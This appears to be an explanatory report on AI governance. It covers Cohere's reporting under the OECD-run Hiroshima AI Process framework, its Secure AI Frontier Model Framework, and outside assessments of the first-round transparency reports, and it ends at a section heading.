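# Cohere and the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework

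## What the reporting framework is, and when Cohere reported

Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, has no report in the 2025 round of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. Its first report appeared on 2 October 2026. The framework is a voluntary scheme in which organisations answer a public questionnaire about how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, asked for it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum, runs it and publishes the answers. The most direct evidence of Cohere's reporting is the OECD's register of reports, which had 60 entries on 30 November 2026, including one from Cohere.

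Cohere is a Toronto company that sells its Command language models and related software to businesses and governments. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian government about using AI in the public service. The memorandum is non-binding, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. On 16 September 2026 Cohere announced an agreement to combine with the German company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval, with headquarters planned for Toronto and Berlin.

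### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, under Japan's presidency, and told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI systems. The timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), dates the main result to 30 October 2023, when the leaders issued guiding principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

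The Code of Conduct is a voluntary list of 11 actions. According to *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the code recommends a risk-based approach, and its actions include managing risks and incidents and strengthening internal governance, transparency and security. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was applying the code, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics, civil society groups and research institutes.

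The OECD then piloted the draft with 20 organisations in 10 countries, including Canada. The pilot ran from July to 6 September 2024. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July, while the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) gives 19 July. Participants liked the draft's coverage and its close fit with the Code, but 14 of the 20 asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions, and 12 wanted clearer instructions. Nine asked for explanations of terms they found ambiguous, such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Four were concerned about having to disclose confidential or commercially sensitive information.

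The final questionnaire leaves each respondent to define "unreasonable risks", so two companies can both report on them while meaning different things. The pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had a question on how an organisation defines or classifies different types of risk, with unreasonable risks as the example, and the final version opens with nearly the same question.

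The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explained in *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) that the G7 members had agreed on the questionnaire and the procedure for running it. The OECD invited the first reports by 15 April 2025 and accepted later ones on a rolling basis.

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 lettered questions under seven themes. Each theme corresponds to certain of the Code's numbered actions:

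| Theme | Actions of the Code | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 |
| Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 7, 10 | 2 |
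| Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 |

Risk, security and internal governance take up 24 of the 39 questions, and these are the demanding ones for a company that trains its own models. Under risk identification, a respondent describes the tests it uses to decide whether a model is fit to leave development. The form gives the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The respondent also says whether it brings in independent experts and whether outsiders can report risks and vulnerabilities to it.

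The single question on information security has five parts, including how the organisation protects its model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. The governance theme covers staff training, records of how the organisation handled incidents, and what it tells others about those incidents.

Under the form's transparency theme, respondents list what they publish about a system's capabilities, limitations and test results, and say whether they provide information about the sources of their training data. The two questions on content authentication concern whether users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can identify its output through labels or watermarks. The last two themes cover research spending, environmental effects, digital literacy and the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

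Almost all of the form calls for descriptive answers. It has no threshold that a developer must meet and no scale for developers to rate themselves on. A company with no insider threat programme can answer the question on that topic by writing that it has none.

### What a report does not establish

Under the framework, organisations report on themselves. The OECD states on its register that it does not review, screen, verify or redact submissions before publishing them, and that the submitting organisation alone is responsible for their accuracy. The original form ends with a box that respondents tick to confirm that their answers are accurate and truthful to the best of their knowledge.

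Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire also appear, with their names and logos, on a public list under what the OECD calls the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand. According to the OECD, recognition under the brand does not endorse an organisation's practices or AI systems, or certify that the organisation complies with the Code. Taking part also does not count as compliance with any other framework.

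The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires the OECD Secretariat to confirm that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that the links and other supporting materials open. The Secretariat may also ask for further information that it will not publish, but it does not assess the substance of the answers.

Under the same rules, the OECD may delist an organisation that has gone more than a year without completing the questionnaire or has acted inconsistently with its submission. The Secretariat does not verify the answers, so evidence of an inconsistency would presumably have to come from outside, for example from a journalist or a former employee.

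A published report is still some evidence of an organisation's practices, because it puts specific statements on the record under the organisation's name, which customers, researchers and regulators can compare with its conduct. This is much weaker than proof that the practices exist. A missing report also doesn't prove that a company lacks risk practices, since it may describe them elsewhere. Cohere had published its own risk document, the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, in February 2025, the month the Reporting Framework opened.

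### Cohere's place in the record

Cohere is not on the earliest list connected with the scheme. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations that joined the task force behind the framework's design. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and one Canadian company, the software firm OpenText.

Public documents do not show whether Cohere took part in the 2024 pilot. Canada was among the 10 countries, so at least one Canadian participant must have responded, but the official accounts give only countries and types of organisation. The G7 members had decided to keep the pilot submissions confidential so that participants would be candid.

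At the launch in February 2025, the OECD (2025) named 13 companies, seven Japanese and six American, that had already pledged to complete the questionnaire. Cohere was not among them. All 13 filed in 2025, though Amazon's report came out only on 31 October, and 12 organisations that were not on the launch list also filed. Cohere's absence from that list therefore shows little by itself, and the lists of actual submissions are better evidence.

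The earliest of those is in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first published reports and listed the 19 organisations behind them. They included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also a Korean preparatory school and a very small Romanian firm, MGOIT, whose report was the first, on 15 February. Cohere was not on the list. The register dates the last of the 19 reports, from the Japanese company Rakuten, to 23 April 2025.

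Five more reports followed between late May and mid-November, from TELUS Digital, Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), independently confirms the total at that point. Its table lists 24 submissions from 2025, with the country, size and page count of each, and does not include Cohere.

The register includes one 2025 report that the Brookings table lacks, from the Indian technology company Infosys, dated 29 December. It brings the first round to 25 reports, which matches the total in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

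Two related companies from Canada appear in the first round. The telecommunications company TELUS has an entry dated 11 April 2025, and TELUS Digital, its technology services business, has one dated 28 May. Neither report is by or about Cohere. The table by Bogen and colleagues lists TELUS's report at 23 pages and TELUS Digital's at 43, compared with 10 for Anthropic's and 60 for Microsoft's.

Other companies besides Cohere were absent. Meta, Mistral AI and the American data company Databricks had all sat on the task force, but none filed in 2025.

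Cohere did not file in the first months of 2026 either. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 25 participating organisations on 1 May 2026, the same number as at the end of December, and the register has no entries from the months between.

Cohere's name first appears on 28 May 2026, when the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, a revised questionnaire that combines tick-box and written answers. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) listed Cohere among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report with the new version. The pledge did not guarantee a report, since Mistral AI also made it and had no entry on the register at the end of November.

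Cohere submitted its report, as it had committed to do. The OECD register lists the report under Canada, with a reporting period of the third quarter of 2026 and a publication date of 2 October 2026. Three other Canadian organisations, TELUS, OpenText and League, have entries with the same publication date.

Of the 35 reports from 2026, 31 are dated 2 October, which suggests that the OECD released them as a batch. If so, Cohere's report became public on that day, and Cohere may have submitted it some weeks earlier. The OECD had encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September to be included in its next analytical review. Cohere's reporting period of July to September does not show whether the company met that date.

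## What Cohere disclosed in 2025 by other means

On 11 February 2025, four days after the OECD opened the Reporting Framework, Cohere published its 19-page Secure AI Frontier Model Framework. In its announcement, Cohere (2025) linked it to several industry commitments, including those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The document was not a response to the OECD's questions.

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Cohere, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary but fairly specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, give examples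 of situations in which a model would pose such a risk, and describe what it would do if a threshold were reached. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

A company could base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its own safeguards or the setting in which it deployed the model, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached the thresholds.

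Cohere published a frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 companies that had published one and six, including Mistral AI, that had promised one but not published it. But Cohere's framework sets no thresholds for severe risks, and Cohere argues in it against relying on such thresholds.

### The principles and the five components

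Cohere calls its three principles "evidenced risks", "assessed in context" and "holistically managed". It concentrates on risks that are known, measured or observable, judges them in the settings where it and its customers use the models, and builds safety and security work into development. The emphasis on context comes from Cohere's business. A model that looks for patterns in a manufacturer's internal reports has different users and data from a public chatbot, and Cohere argues that the risks and the right precautions differ too.

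The first of the document's five components is risk identification. Cohere starts with what a model can do, and separates malicious use, such as generating content for cybercrime, from harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as errors that hurt a person or group. To find security risks, it uses a list of common vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a database of attacks on AI systems called MITRE ATLAS, and its own analysis of how someone might attack its products. It then rates how likely and how severe the possible harms are in business settings, and gives four examples:

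| Possible harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Prompting a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Prompting a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

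Cohere describes the ratings as illustrative, does not explain the scale, and gives little evidence for the ratings. For discrimination, it mentions a large body of research without citing any. Both "low" ratings assume that Cohere's customers control how their staff use internal systems, as businesses typically do. In fully private deployments, Cohere has no access to a customer's data or computing environment, so it presumably cannot check whether those controls work. It tells these customers that monitoring is their responsibility.

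The second component, risk assessment and mitigation, takes up much of the document. Cohere uses several layers of security controls and aligns them with SOC 2 Type II, a widely used audit standard for data security. It restricts internal access to unreleased model weights especially tightly. Some customers install its models on their own systems in containers (self-contained software packages). Before significant releases, independent testers try to break into the containers and models.

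Cohere aims to prevent harmful outputs in the languages its customers use, keep models within their guardrails, and avoid needless refusals. The guardrails are settings called Safety Modes. A customer in journalism or education can choose the "contextual" mode, which allows content about violent historical events, while an employer can choose the "strict" mode, which prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence. Cohere treats needless refusal as a possible harm in itself, giving the example of a model that refuses to summarise résumés more often when they are not in English.

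Cohere also matches risks to precautions at four stages of a model's life, from data collection to later fine-tuning. During data preparation, for instance, it tracks where data came from and rebalances datasets that represent some groups poorly. After deployment it uses classifiers, blocklists and human review to catch unsafe outputs. Where it can see how customers use a model, it looks for attempts to elicit harmful content and cuts off accounts that abuse the system.

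Risk assurance, the third component, covers how Cohere checks that these precautions work and who decides on a release. The CEO has delegated the final decision to the Chief Scientist, who bases it on a last round of evaluations. Cohere's "bright line" for release is that these tests show no significant regressions compared with its already launched models. It investigates and mitigates any regressions before deployment.

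That standard should stop Cohere's models from getting worse on whatever the tests measure. But it only compares them with earlier models. Cohere names no level of safety that a model must reach, and does not define "significant". The standard could also miss new abilities. If a new model could give useful help with a cyberattack and its predecessor could not, but no test measured this, the model would show no regression and Cohere could release it.

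In one example Cohere gives, its red teamers reworded safety instructions to find cases where a model stopped following them. Cohere then used the data to build a robustness evaluation, which it ran on later versions. Outside parties such as NIST (the US standards agency) and Humane Intelligence may take part in red teaming. The document contains no results from these exercises or from the final evaluations, although Cohere says it publishes its scores on benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text. Customers can also run their own tests with Cohere's support.

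Under transparency, Cohere mostly refers readers to its model cards, usage policy, customer security guides and online Trust Center, which covers data management and compliance. Under research and outside engagement, it describes its research lab, Cohere For AI, which supports a community of over 3,000 researchers and gives some of them subsidised access to Cohere's models. It also reports a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, and work with standards groups, including the Coalition for Secure AI, which it helped found. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute commented on the framework, but Cohere does not say what they recommended or what it changed as a result.

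Cohere called the document a first version and promised updates. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows updates to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none to Cohere's. On 10 December, Cohere did publish another post on its governance policies and practices, *Building trust in AI* (2025).

### Evidenced risks or thresholds set in advance

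Cohere declined to set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, which other developers include in their frameworks. Amazon, for example, promises additional safeguards if a model could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Cohere argues that the research behind such thresholds is too immature. It accepts that long-term risks deserve consideration, though it says more bluntly in the announcement, "We are not focused on speculative risks". It argues that studies of whether models will gain these capabilities, and whether real harm would follow, often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about or a developed method for measuring it. Its main example is biological weapons. Cohere objects that existing studies consider access to information but leave out the other steps needed to make a weapon, and that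 they don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. It therefore bases its release decisions on risks that it can measure or observe today and that matter to customers in fields such as finance and healthcare.

This view has some merit. A threshold is of little use if no test can show whether a model has reached it, and biased hiring tools and insecure code can already harm people.

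The case for setting thresholds anyway is that waiting for better evidence could be very harmful. Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from them, and dangerous capabilities could appear before adequate safeguards exist. Explicit limits also help outsiders hold a company to account. If a company writes down what it would find intolerable before it has a valuable model to sell, outsiders can notice if it later relaxes that standard.

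*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The three companies took these precautions under much the same uncertainty that Cohere gives as a reason for leaving these risks out.

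Developers can also supply some of the evidence that Cohere says is missing. Amazon's framework describes "uplift studies", controlled trials that compare people with and without access to a model, but Cohere does not report running any.

In practice, however, thresholds have not bound companies very tightly. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at danger thresholds. This is a good reason not to rely on thresholds alone. Still, the reviewers could identify the retreat because the companies had put their commitments in writing, and Cohere's document has no such commitment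 to compare with its later conduct.

Cohere's "bright line" is hard to count as the kind of threshold it promised at Seoul. The commitments allow several ways of defining a threshold, but it has to mark the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. A model can be no worse than its predecessor and still pose an intolerable risk. Cohere also gives no examples of intolerable situations and does not commit to withholding a model if it cannot reduce a severe risk. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Cohere could perhaps argue that they don't apply, but it does not do so, and it put "Frontier Model" in the document's title.

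On a plain reading, Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework but not its promise to set thresholds. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully met the commitments.

### Five questions from the 2025 questionnaire

Cohere's document covers some of the same topics as the OECD's original questionnaire. The comparison below is this report's own, and Cohere did not present the document as a response to the questionnaire.

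| Topic and question | Result | What Cohere's document contains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification (1a): how does the organisation define or classify risks, such as unreasonable risks? | Answered | Categories for risks from model capabilities, risks to systems, and harms to individuals and society. No definition of an unreasonable risk. |
| Testing before release (1c): how does it test whether a model is fit to leave development? | Answered | Red teaming, penetration tests, a final evaluation and a standard for release. |
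| Incident reports (1d): does it use them, including those from other organisations, to identify risks? | Answered in part | Use of public databases of attacks and vulnerabilities, and channels for outsiders to report flaws. No mention of incident reports as such. |
| Governance (4a): how is risk management part of its governance, and when does it update its policies? | Answered in part | The Chief Scientist's authority over releases and a general promise of updates. No schedule, risk committee or role for the board. |
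| Content provenance (5a and 5b): can users tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and identify its output? | Left open | No mention of notices to users, labels or watermarks. |

The first row depends on a generous reading. Respondents can answer the question by either defining or classifying risks, and Cohere classifies them. It does not say which risks it considers unreasonable.

The document has less on incidents than the table suggests. Cohere explains how outsiders can report a vulnerability and says it fixes vulnerabilities, but it does not answer the form's other questions on incidents (4d to 4f), which are about keeping records and informing others.

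### Outside assessments of Cohere's framework

Cohere received the lowest score of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues, a team at the organisation SaferAI, assessed in December 2025. They scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

| Group of criteria | Cohere | Median | Highest score |
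|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 12% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Cohere's low score is partly due to its rejection of thresholds. Many of the criteria concern how much risk a company will accept, what would show that it has reached that limit, and what it would do then, so a company that rejects thresholds loses points on all of them. The assessors did treat the "no significant regressions" standard as a statement of how much risk Cohere accepts, but found it vague and gave it 10%.

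Cohere's view of severe risks does not explain its governance score, though. It received 0% for internal audit and 0% for reporting on risk to senior management and the board. A company that worried only about biased outputs and data leaks could still do both.

The assessors gave Cohere 75% for prioritizing severe and probable risks, the best result of the 12 on that criterion. They gave it partial credit, 25%, for the Chief Scientist's role. They objected that Cohere does not indicate what would change its mind about the risks it leaves out.

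These scores measure documents, and the assessors did not look at model cards or internal practice. They acknowledge that a company with strong practices and sparse documentation could score too low. They also set a deliberately demanding benchmark, on which a framework that combined the best provisions from all 12 companies would score only 54%. The assessors disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

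*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) used a wider range of evidence. It credited Cohere with external red teaming because the company had taken part in a public exercise, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. It found no evidence that Cohere's bug bounty programme covered AI systems. It also found that Cohere reported tests for toxicity and bias, but none for severe risks such as those involving chemical or biological weapons and child safety.

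Two of these findings seem to conflict with Cohere's framework of February 2025, in which the company reports tests for child sexual abuse material and a bug bounty programme that promotes AI security. The researchers' source for Cohere's evaluations dates from 2024, which may explain part of the difference. The two documents agree on chemical and biological weapons, since Cohere reports no tests for these in its framework either.

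## How observers judged the first-round reports

Observers who assessed the first round in 2025 and early 2026 judged other organisations' reports, because Cohere had not yet filed one. Most of the praise came from the OECD, which runs the framework, and from companies that took part. The most detailed criticism came from a joint study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit whose researchers had also commented on Cohere's own framework.

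### The favourable assessments

Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the reports for the OECD in September 2025. The sample included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Amazon, which reported later.

*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the analysis, reports that the organisations described several layers of protection. They filtered training data, fine-tuned models, moderated outputs, released systems in stages and used standard security measures such as penetration testing. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, the approach Cohere rejected. Many organisations had brought AI into their existing governance through dedicated teams, committees or board oversight. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish model cards, while those that sell to other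 businesses, as Cohere does, disclosed information mainly through contracts.

The analysis also found gaps. Few organisations outside the largest firms used watermarks or other technical ways to mark AI output, and companies worked with civil society less than with academics and governments. The OECD (2025) added in its press release that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society.

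All of this describes what the organisations reported, which the OECD does not verify. The finding that investment in AI safety is growing presumably rests on the companies' own accounts, because the first round had no earlier round to compare with.

Still, the participants disclosed much more than most large companies do. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. A company that answers 39 questions about its risk management, even loosely, tells outsiders more than those companies did.

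For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed representatives of 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly the people who had written the answers. The interviewees had five audiences in mind: international bodies, policymakers, business customers and partners, the general public, and their own colleagues. Some companies volunteered because they wanted to influence regulation or show that they were ready for it. Others wanted to give customers the information they need when choosing a supplier.

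Many interviewees also valued preparing the report, because it made departments coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. Several companies gave examples at a Tokyo event in November 2025, described in Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026). Naohiro Furukawa had handled AI governance at the Japanese company ABEJA alone since 2020, and some of the questions made him notice aspects he had overlooked. Rakuten found that it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. NTT, a telecommunications company, reported more enquiries from institutional investors, though it linked them to its talks and other publicity, not specifically to its report.

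This is decent evidence that filling in the form can help a company understand its own practices, but weaker evidence that the form makes AI systems safer, since none of these examples involves a specific safeguard that a company added as a result. The interviews also left out some important participants. All 11 companies were large and seven were Japanese, and the researchers could not arrange interviews with Anthropic or with any of the five small and medium-sized organisations among the first 19 participants. The researchers were also not entirely independent of the framework, since Ema had invited ABEJA to take part and later led work on a handbook for companies preparing reports.

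The industry group Business at OECD was also positive. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance and expected the common format to make companies' risk measures easier to compare. The group issued the statement on 14 April 2025, before the OECD announced the first reports, so it was judging the framework's design. Comparability turned out to be one of the reports' main weaknesses.

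### The Brookings study

In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues published the broadest review of the first round. They read the 24 reports then available, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. Unlike the OECD and the Tokyo researchers, they also sought out organisations that knew of the framework but had not filed.

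The survey drew 110 responses, with researchers the largest group. The authors used convenience sampling, taking whoever replied to their invitations on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness in the AI industry as a whole is probably lower, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI governance tend to follow the subject.

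The review of the reports themselves is stronger evidence, because the reports are public and anyone can check it. It found that the organisations had approached the same questionnaire in very different ways:

| Feature | How the 24 reports divided |
|---|---|
| Scope | 13 covered the whole organisation, 10 combined company policies with specific models, 1 concentrated on specific models |
| Point of view | 8 wrote mainly as developers, 6 as deployers, 10 took a mixed or other approach |
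| Size of organisation | 18 large, 3 medium-sized, 3 with fewer than 10 employees |
| Length | 9 to 60 pages |

Half of the reports ran to 17 pages or fewer, according to Bogen and colleagues' page counts. A report's length did not always reflect the company's size or how much it had to report. MGOIT, one of the three smallest organisations, wrote 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic. TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

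The study's main criticism is that most answers were general and hard for outsiders to verify. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well these worked. On privacy, they tended to say that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data or model outputs. Most did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or pilot ones. A statement that a company tests its models for bias, for example, could refer to a routine check on every release or to a trial on one product.

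Some companies with plenty of resources gave surprisingly little detail. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, relied heavily on links to their own policies and system cards. About a third of all participants used links extensively, and some gave links instead of answers. This is reasonable when a company has already published a long document, since copying it into a form adds little. But the linked pages can change or disappear, which makes it hard to compare a company's answers from one year to the next.

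Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how, so a general answer was enough to complete them. The questions also suited some participants poorly. Small providers often had little information about the models they bought from others, and a consulting firm used its report to describe how it advises clients.

The study found that reporting could help organisations identify gaps, consolidate policies and build trust, much as the Tokyo interviewees had said. It also concluded that business customers could learn from the reports how a supplier identifies risks and who manages them, and that companies could compare their practices with their peers'.

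Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports in 2025, donate to Brookings. Co-author Joshua Meltzer had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The authors disclose both facts and state that donations did not influence their findings. Such ties would more likely soften criticism of the companies than sharpen it, so readers have more reason to be cautious about the benefits the study reports than about the faults.

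### Flexibility and comparability

The OECD left most questions open so that very different organisations could take part. As a result, a customer comparing two suppliers may find that one has described its whole company and the other a few models. Ema and colleagues interviewed people who had not known which to describe, and noticed that companies used words such as "safety" and "quality" in different senses. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also attributed part of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured form.

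Some interviewees defended the open format, arguing that the vague definition of "advanced AI systems" had allowed more organisations to join, including those working with small language models or AI agents. A stricter form might have discouraged them or made them answer questions irrelevant to their work.

The two sides are fairly close on what to do. The OECD reported that participants asked for structured answer options and separate tracks for developers and deployers. Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, some quantitative measures, examples of good answers and possibly a set of minimum expectations. They also suggested a lighter version for organisations that would struggle with the full form. Ema and colleagues, however, advised against changing the single questionnaire for different audiences and proposed that each organisation state at the top whom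 it was writing for. That would help readers understand why two reports differ, but it would not make the reports much easier to compare.

The dispute is partly about whether a more structured format discourages organisations from reporting. The OECD published more reports in 2026, when version 2.0 offered tick-box answers, than in 2025, which is some evidence that it does not. But the OECD was also recruiting more widely by then, so the format may not explain the increase.

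The other question is whether structure makes the reports easier to compare. Researchers could test this by having several people answer the same factual questions from each report, such as who can stop a release, and measuring how often they agree. Saeri and colleagues ran a similar check on other corporate documents, asking people whether a passage acknowledged an AI risk. Agreement between pairs of human coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If readers differ that much on a yes-or-no question about ordinary prose, they would probably differ at least as much on the open answers in the first round. If they agreed clearly more on the tick-box reports, that would be a good argument for structure.

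### Self-reporting and outside audit

None of these reviewers asks the OECD to audit the reports. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent party has audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues call verification a fundamental prerequisite but suggest that outside audits might belong in schemes separate from the framework. They also suggest that any evaluation should consider an organisation's industry and culture.

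These positions are compatible, since a company could have an audit done elsewhere and describe it in its report. It is harder to decide how far to trust a report without an audit. Participants can point out that a false public statement could embarrass them. Audits also cost money, and small organisations already found it hard to spare staff for the questionnaire.

The Brookings proposal seems right whatever the answer, because a company that has had no audit would only have to say so, and readers would then know how much weight to give its claims.

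The first-round studies can't show how accurate the reports were. The OECD summarised them, Ema and colleagues mostly spoke to the people who wrote them, and Bogen and colleagues compared their contents. The finding that companies blurred current and planned practices shows that the writing was unclear, but it doesn't show that any company made a false claim. An independent reviewer could take a sample of specific claims, such as that a company red-teams its models before release, and ask for dated records in confidence. If the records supported nearly all the claims, audits would add little beyond reassurance. If many claims turned out to describe plans or one-off trials, the case for requiring outside checks would be much stronger.

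### Peer learning and public accountability

Participants mostly wanted the reports to help companies learn from each other, and they did not want rankings. At a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD recorded the same objection, that rankings could penalise honesty and deter participation. For instance, a company that admits it has no watermarking might score below one that avoids the question.

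Ema and colleagues largely accepted this. They cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it, and argued that a report should earn credit for openness. In a handbook for companies, Tokyo College (2026) likewise puts steady improvement and honesty about the current situation ahead of perfect compliance.

The objection has some merit in a voluntary scheme, where a company that dislikes its score can leave. But the organisations raising it are the ones that would be scored. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparisons that expose gaps in their practices. They also see a drawback in having no comparisons, since a company with strong practices gains little reputation from a report if outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company with weak ones.

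A ranking can avoid being superficial by quoting the evidence for its scores, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored companies' safety frameworks. They gave Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture", for example, citing its statement that employees can report concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. Readers can check that score and disagree with it. But the example also shows why Goodhart's law is a problem, because another company could raise its score by adding a similar sentence whether or not its employees trusted the arrangement.

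It is also unclear how much the first-round reports added to what outsiders could already find. At the November event, Koichi Takagi of the telecommunications company KDDI said his team had put KDDI's name into each question and used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to draft the answers, as Tokyo College reports. Staff then reviewed and adjusted the drafts. Takagi considered this effective because the framework has companies reorganise information they have already disclosed. A report produced this way may save readers time, but it gives them few new statements to hold the company to. Other companies, however, had to collect new information, according to Ema and colleagues.

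Climate reporting offers some evidence that public disclosure can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to publish the figures in their annual reports. The first-round AI reports, however, were voluntary and contained few numbers, whereas emissions are measured in a common unit.

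The Brookings survey asked participants whether completing the form had encouraged changes to their internal policies, but the published findings give no tally of the answers. The authors recommend that companies explain in later reports how their governance has changed and whether the framework contributed. If companies mostly traced changes to reading other reports or filling in their own, that would support the participants' view of the framework. If the changes mostly followed questions from customers, investors or journalists, public pressure would deserve more of the credit. The authors also suggest that governments and large deployers take good reports into account in procurement, which would give more people a reason to read them.

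Someone could also test the fear of rankings by publishing scores for one round, with the supporting passages, and checking whether low-scoring companies file again and whether companies become less willing to admit what they do not do.

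## Version 2.0 and Cohere's report of October 2026

For its 2026 report, Cohere answered a different questionnaire from the one first-round participants completed. The register shows that Cohere filed the report, but its text was not accessible, so none of Cohere's answers appear below.

### What changed in the questionnaire

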